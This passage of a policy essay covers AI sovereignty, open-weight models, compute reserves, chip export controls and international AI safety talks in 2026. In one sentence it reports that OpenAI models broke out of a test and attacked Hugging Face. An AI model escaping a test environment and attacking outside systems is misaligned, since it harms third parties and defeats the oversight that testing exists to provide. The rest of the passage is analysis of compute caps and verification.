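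Open models help defenders who have not been invited to use restricted ones. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. Defenders can also use an open model to search secret code for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. Moonshot similarly argues that open models can help secure old software that rarely gets a professional security review.

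The Firefox experiment shows the limit of this argument. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where to look. Wider access therefore helps a cloud company that can update its machines in an hour much more than a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

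Allied defenders could get much of the benefit without holding the weights. A supply guarantee could put them on a list of approved users, which would let them start work at the same time as American banks, and the developer could still monitor how they used the model.

Leaving the strongest models with a few American companies is also dangerous. The US National Security Agency, which attacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, uses Mythos. Allies that could not get Mythos had reason to wonder what it might find in their systems. A small group of suppliers can also raise prices together or make the same mistake at the same time, and Abecassis and colleagues worry that a few companies would decide which values the models promote.

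These are good arguments for having several suppliers and giving allied defenders early access, but weaker ones for publishing the strongest model available, because publication gives attackers the model at the same time as defenders and cannot be reversed.

### Which policies add most to proliferation

| Policy, from most to least | Main way it could spread capability | How much it seems to add | How firm the evidence is |
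|---|---|---|---|
| National models | A strong model with published weights | Little today; a lot if it became the best open model | Good on what open models can do, weak on what governments will publish |
| Domestic-capacity mandates | Closed weights at more sites, and chips that can also train | Some, mainly through theft | Thin; a few leaks, no publicly known theft from a foreign data centre |
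| Guaranteed supply | More users to misuse or copy a model | Little, and possibly less than nothing if buyers stop building | Thin; it relies on a few reactions to lost access |
| Reserves | Idle chips and copies of published models | Almost nothing | Mostly reasoning, but attackers need very little hardware |

The order of the table depends on details that governments control. A reserve would move to the top if it held the weights of a closed frontier model, as some countries might demand after June. A national model would drop towards the bottom if its government kept the weights private and let hospitals and companies use it through a monitored service.

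A government that wants to publish its model could at least do what Moonshot did and measure how well the model hacks with and without the security material in its training data. It could also ask AISI or a similar institute to test the model before publication and compare it with the best open model at the time. South Korea has not yet built its larger model, so it can still write these conditions into the contracts.

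## Effects on international agreements about AI safety

A government can write safety conditions into its own contracts, but it needs an agreement with other governments to limit what they build. Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs, open data centres to inspectors, or pause the training of stronger models. Members of any such agreement need to know how much compute the others have. A government with a compute reserve has reasons to hide the reserve's size and location, as China does with its grain stocks.

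### How undeclared chips undermine a cap

A cap would probably limit the number of calculations, or operations, that a developer may spend on training one model. The time a hidden cluster needs to reach that limit is:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

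Suppose a country has 100,000 undeclared accelerators, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's late-2024 B200. At 40% utilisation they perform a total of 10²⁰ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 116 days. With the current B300, which has about 3.4 times the processing power of an H100, the same run takes 85 days.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that 10²⁶ operations was becoming the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny of a training run, and that the largest runs might reach 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030.

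| Undeclared chips | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 158 years |
| 100,000 B200s | 12 days | 116 days | 63 years |
| 100,000 B300s | 9 days | 85 days | 47 years |
| 10,000 B200s | 116 days | 3.2 years | 634 years |

A hidden reserve of this size could therefore provide enough compute to exceed a low cap on training runs within weeks or months, but it would be too small to exceed a cap set at the size of the largest runs expected in 2030.

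Inspectors could not find a hidden cluster of 100,000 B200s in China by subtracting the country's declared chips from its known imports. The cluster would have the processing power of about 250,000 H100s, or what Nvidia ships every four days. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled chips in China is about five times the size of the cluster.

It would be easier to find the building that houses a compute reserve, which would draw something like 200 megawatts, than to tell what the machines inside are doing. An idle reserve is the easiest kind to check, because a secret training run would show up on the electricity meter. A reserve that customers use every day costs less than a fifth as much, but a secret run could be hidden among their jobs.

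A cap also weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations will take an eighth of that in two years. The hidden B200s could then train it in about two weeks. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise, so that it applies only to a few of the largest models. That makes sense for regulating the frontier, but a cap meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to fall.

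Reserves would make a halt less stable too. If countries agreed to stop training and to stop making new chips, the one with the largest stock could restart first. The others would know this, and some might refuse to stop.

### Does self-sufficiency feed an arms race?

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, argues that the drive for self-sufficiency makes international cooperation less likely to start. Under what Frazier calls weak sovereignty, a country lets trusted allies control part of its AI supply. Under strong sovereignty, everything from chips to energy is domestic. Governments find the very high cost of strong sovereignty easiest to justify on grounds of national security. Control then passes to approved institutions with ties to the military, and defence projects get the attention and the money. Other governments respond defensively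 with programmes of their own, and together they create the rivalry they feared.

Events in the United States, such as the Pentagon's request for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in 2027, fit this account fairly well. It fits other countries badly, because most national models translate documents, answer citizens' questions or handle a language that American companies neglect, and no military is racing to match Switzerland's Apertus. Frazier also feared that national programmes would deprive open-source AI of resources. In 2026 security researchers worried instead that strong open models were spreading too fast.

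The argument therefore concerns a kind of sovereignty that almost no country outside the United States and China can afford. It applies best to the proposed joint frontier model.

Even limited independence can help safety, because a country with an alternative can refuse unsafe terms. Suppose a supplier offers a health ministry its newest model on condition that the ministry's experts do not test it first. A ministry whose hospitals cannot run without that supplier will probably accept, but one that has a good open model on its own machines can refuse and wait. The same fallback would also let a government refuse inspections that all other governments had accepted. Independence makes a government freer to follow its own preferences, so its effect on safety depends on those preferences.

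Frazier proposes two remedies. The first is for each country to set up a fund for civilian AI, financed partly by a fixed share of its military AI budget, such as 5%. For the United States, 5% of the Pentagon's AI request would be about $1.5 billion a year, and it could create the fund without negotiating with anyone. The second is a set of access agreements under which governments share technology by default and have to justify withholding it. Countries that accepted monitoring and inspections would get preferential access to scarce goods such as advanced chips.

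### Tying chip imports to safety rules

Belfield proposes the Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty based on that incentive. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards for training frontier models and check that countries enforce them. Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would sell large quantities of the best accelerators only to countries the agency had found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. A country found non-compliant could resume its imports by complying.

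The agreement would need few founding members because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. It would also cover few goods, since by Belfield's estimate only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. It could start with a registry of who owns these chips, based on reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), followed by random audits. Later chips might have their location checked by how quickly they respond to a signal, or might slow down unless an outside party keeps renewing a digital certificate.

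The threat to withhold chips only works if countries cannot stockpile them. Belfield says state-of-the-art chips are "hard to stockpile" because they go out of date within years or even months. That is right about the frontier, but Huawei's two-year store of foreign memory suggests the sanction would still take effect slowly. A country that bought many chips before breaking an agreement could probably keep training useful models for at least two years, and a large reserve would give it more computing power to do so.

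Belfield considers three objections:

- **Smuggling.** The agreement would reward smugglers and encourage countries to make their own chips. In 2024 Belfield thought that smuggling was fairly small and home-made chips were years away. This answer has aged badly, since smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute and Huawei now makes its own in large numbers.
- **Unfairness.** Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Belfield accepts that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this.
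- **China.** Beijing might see the agreement as one more hostile act. Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way out of controls that already exist. But China has since kept out H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, so access to American chips may be a weaker reward than it looked.

A chip that must keep renewing a certificate would no longer protect its owner against a cut-off, because it would slow down without outside approval. After June, many governments would see this as a "kill switch". Belfield mentions that several parties could share control of a chip, which would help if no single government could refuse the certificate. The agreement should also require someone to sell chips, because, as Belfield describes it, certified countries may import them but nobody has to supply them. The British scheme for reactor fuel solved this with a legal duty to issue export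 licences.

The United States has begun to build some of the controls on compute that an AI safety agreement would need, but without such an agreement. On 16 November 2026 it began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it thinks chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up in China. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's unenforced framework for chip exports, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres anywhere will also need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the change will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries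 such as Malaysia and Thailand.

To comply with the rule, data centres will have to identify their largest customers, which is the kind of reporting Belfield wanted. But the rule depends on where customers are based and where chips might leak, and it doesn't reward countries for regulating AI well. It also shows that American law can restrict how owners use chips already installed abroad, so those chips give less protection than they seemed to.

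### How much influence importing countries have

Belfield's plan relies on a handful of American allies, but many AI safety groups hope for more from middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI developer. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls that hope untenable. Frontier development happens in the United States and China, and he sees no way an American government would let another country dictate what its companies build. Developers that find a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington to push back. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known attempt at such a rule, has become unpopular and been repeatedly delayed.

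He thinks such rules worked best when they drew little public attention. Officials could agree on technical standards quietly, and companies found it easiest to apply them everywhere, as many did with Europe's data protection law. AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks the effort does harm, because safety groups ask their own countries to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause and lose influence at home. He would rather they helped middle powers prepare for AI, for example by defending against criminals who misuse it.

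Leicht concedes that countries with a large part of the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal". That is true of an embargo, but countries can use their leverage in less damaging ways. Japan and the Netherlands have often been late to match American controls on chipmaking equipment without ruining their economies. They could ask for something in return for matching the controls on time, such as access to American models for their safety testers.

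Europe may soon test the other half of Leicht's argument, which it would support if the European Commission backed down under American pressure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December.

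Middle powers can also test models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Fable and Kimi K3. Developers fix problems the testers find and other governments use the results, but testing does not give Britain a veto over what anyone builds.

Testing also depends on access, which the June order denied to the institute and every other foreign user. Access to open models is more secure, since a country with a few dozen accelerators can test them without anyone's permission. To test closed models, a country needs cooperation from both the developer and the US government. Domestic compute therefore gives a country less influence over safety than a dependable right of access would.

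Leicht thinks middle powers in a stronger position might once again affect how AI develops, even as a third centre of gravity. He expects them to get there by pursuing their own interests, and self-sufficiency policies are one way of doing that. So he may disagree with the safety groups more about the order of steps than about the goal.

### Dependence and catastrophe

Middle powers would also have to want stronger safety rules, and many have other priorities. The experts at the Carnegie-Stanford workshop thought debates about AI sovereignty mostly concern dependence on foreign companies, exploitation and subordination to the great powers. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI agents that escape control seem remote by comparison, according to Stanford FSI. The memo summarises an expert discussion held when anger about the June order was at its height, so it is weaker evidence than a survey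 of governments.

In a March report, Chatham House (2026) similarly attributes the failure of international AI governance more to politics than to a lack of foresight. It argues that the United States and China put national advantage first, while middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in capacity. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use it to get countries to cooperate.

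Both analyses suggest that harm from AI could change priorities. The workshop's example was a powerful model, available to anyone, that disrupts critical infrastructure across borders. Britain may have had a mild version of this in late November, when attackers hit its work and pensions ministry. The government is still investigating, but says the speed and nature of the attack suggest that the attackers used AI. Days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. But Britain had worried about frontier AI for years, so its reaction is weak evidence of how Brazil or Indonesia would respond.

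Fear of dependence can also help people who want safety rules. Many countries will see a treaty that only restricts what they may build as another way of keeping them dependent, as they saw the reactor fuel banks. A treaty that also guaranteed supply would address that fear, and countries might accept inspectors more readily in return for reliable access to chips or models. Negotiators have so far kept safety rules and supply guarantees separate.

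### Diplomacy in December 2026

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
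4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

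The guardrails include nothing about supply, compute or access to models. The closest thing to a promise of access is Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The omission matters most for the third guardrail, since independent experts cannot check a model once an export order has cut off their access to it. Britain could ask the G20 to exempt government testers from such orders. Washington would give up little by agreeing, because there would be few testers and it would know who they were.

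When President Xi visited Washington in September, he and President Trump set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which summarises the White House fact sheet, covers supply only for goods other than AI compute and models. China plans to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, Trump urged Xi to refine more petroleum, and the two countries are still working on American shortages of rare earths.

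Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

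Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Beijing had condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report does not mention this agreement, chips or access to models.

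Undeclared compute does not yet threaten these talks, because neither government has proposed a cap. Countries can exchange testing methods and incident reports without knowing the size of each other's reserves. If the talks moved on to limits, both sides would need an inventory of chips, and the November rule gives China another reason to conceal its chips.

### A shared reserve with common reporting

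Governments might be more willing to declare their chips if doing so brought some protection. The International Energy Agency is one model, because its members report their oil stocks and release them together. An equivalent for compute would help members through a supply cut-off, and its records could later support a cap on compute.

If ten countries each kept 10,000 B200s available, the 100,000 chips could serve about 12 million office workers during a cut-off, by the estimate for Kimi K3 above. The arrangement would also be fairly safe, because no country would have enough chips in one place to train a large model quickly. At 40% utilisation, one country's chips would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Linking the ten sites for one training run would be slow and hard to hide.

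The IEA's 90-day rule for oil stocks has no direct equivalent for AI, because computing power cannot be stored. Members could instead promise a fixed share of the computing power installed in their country, recalculated every year so that the reserve keeps pace with the world's growing stock of chips. They would also need to store the same open-weight model and replace it every few months. They would have to agree in advance who could use the reserve, since a cut-off like the one in June takes effect within hours.

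Like the Asian rice reserve, a shared compute reserve would be weakest when every member was short at once, as would happen if an American order cut off all foreign users. The reserve would have to be large enough to supply every member's hospitals, banks and emergency services at the same time, which probably means excluding ordinary offices.

The reporting could support a safety agreement only if it covered all large clusters, including those outside the reserve. Belfield suggests that governments begin by sharing limited, aggregated information about the data centres on their territory. Members might accept that, but military sites would be the hardest to include. A country could accurately declare its 10,000 reserve chips and hide ten times as many in a classified building, so members would need some right to inspect.

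The most difficult question is whether to admit the United States. The IEA's members founded it to protect themselves against a threat from outside producers. In AI, the most likely source of a cut-off is the United States, which has 72% of the world's compute. If it joined, it could block use of the reserve when the others needed it. If it stayed out, the register would miss most of the chips that a cap would have to cover. Importing countries could own and control the reserve, while the United States, and ideally China, joined only the register.
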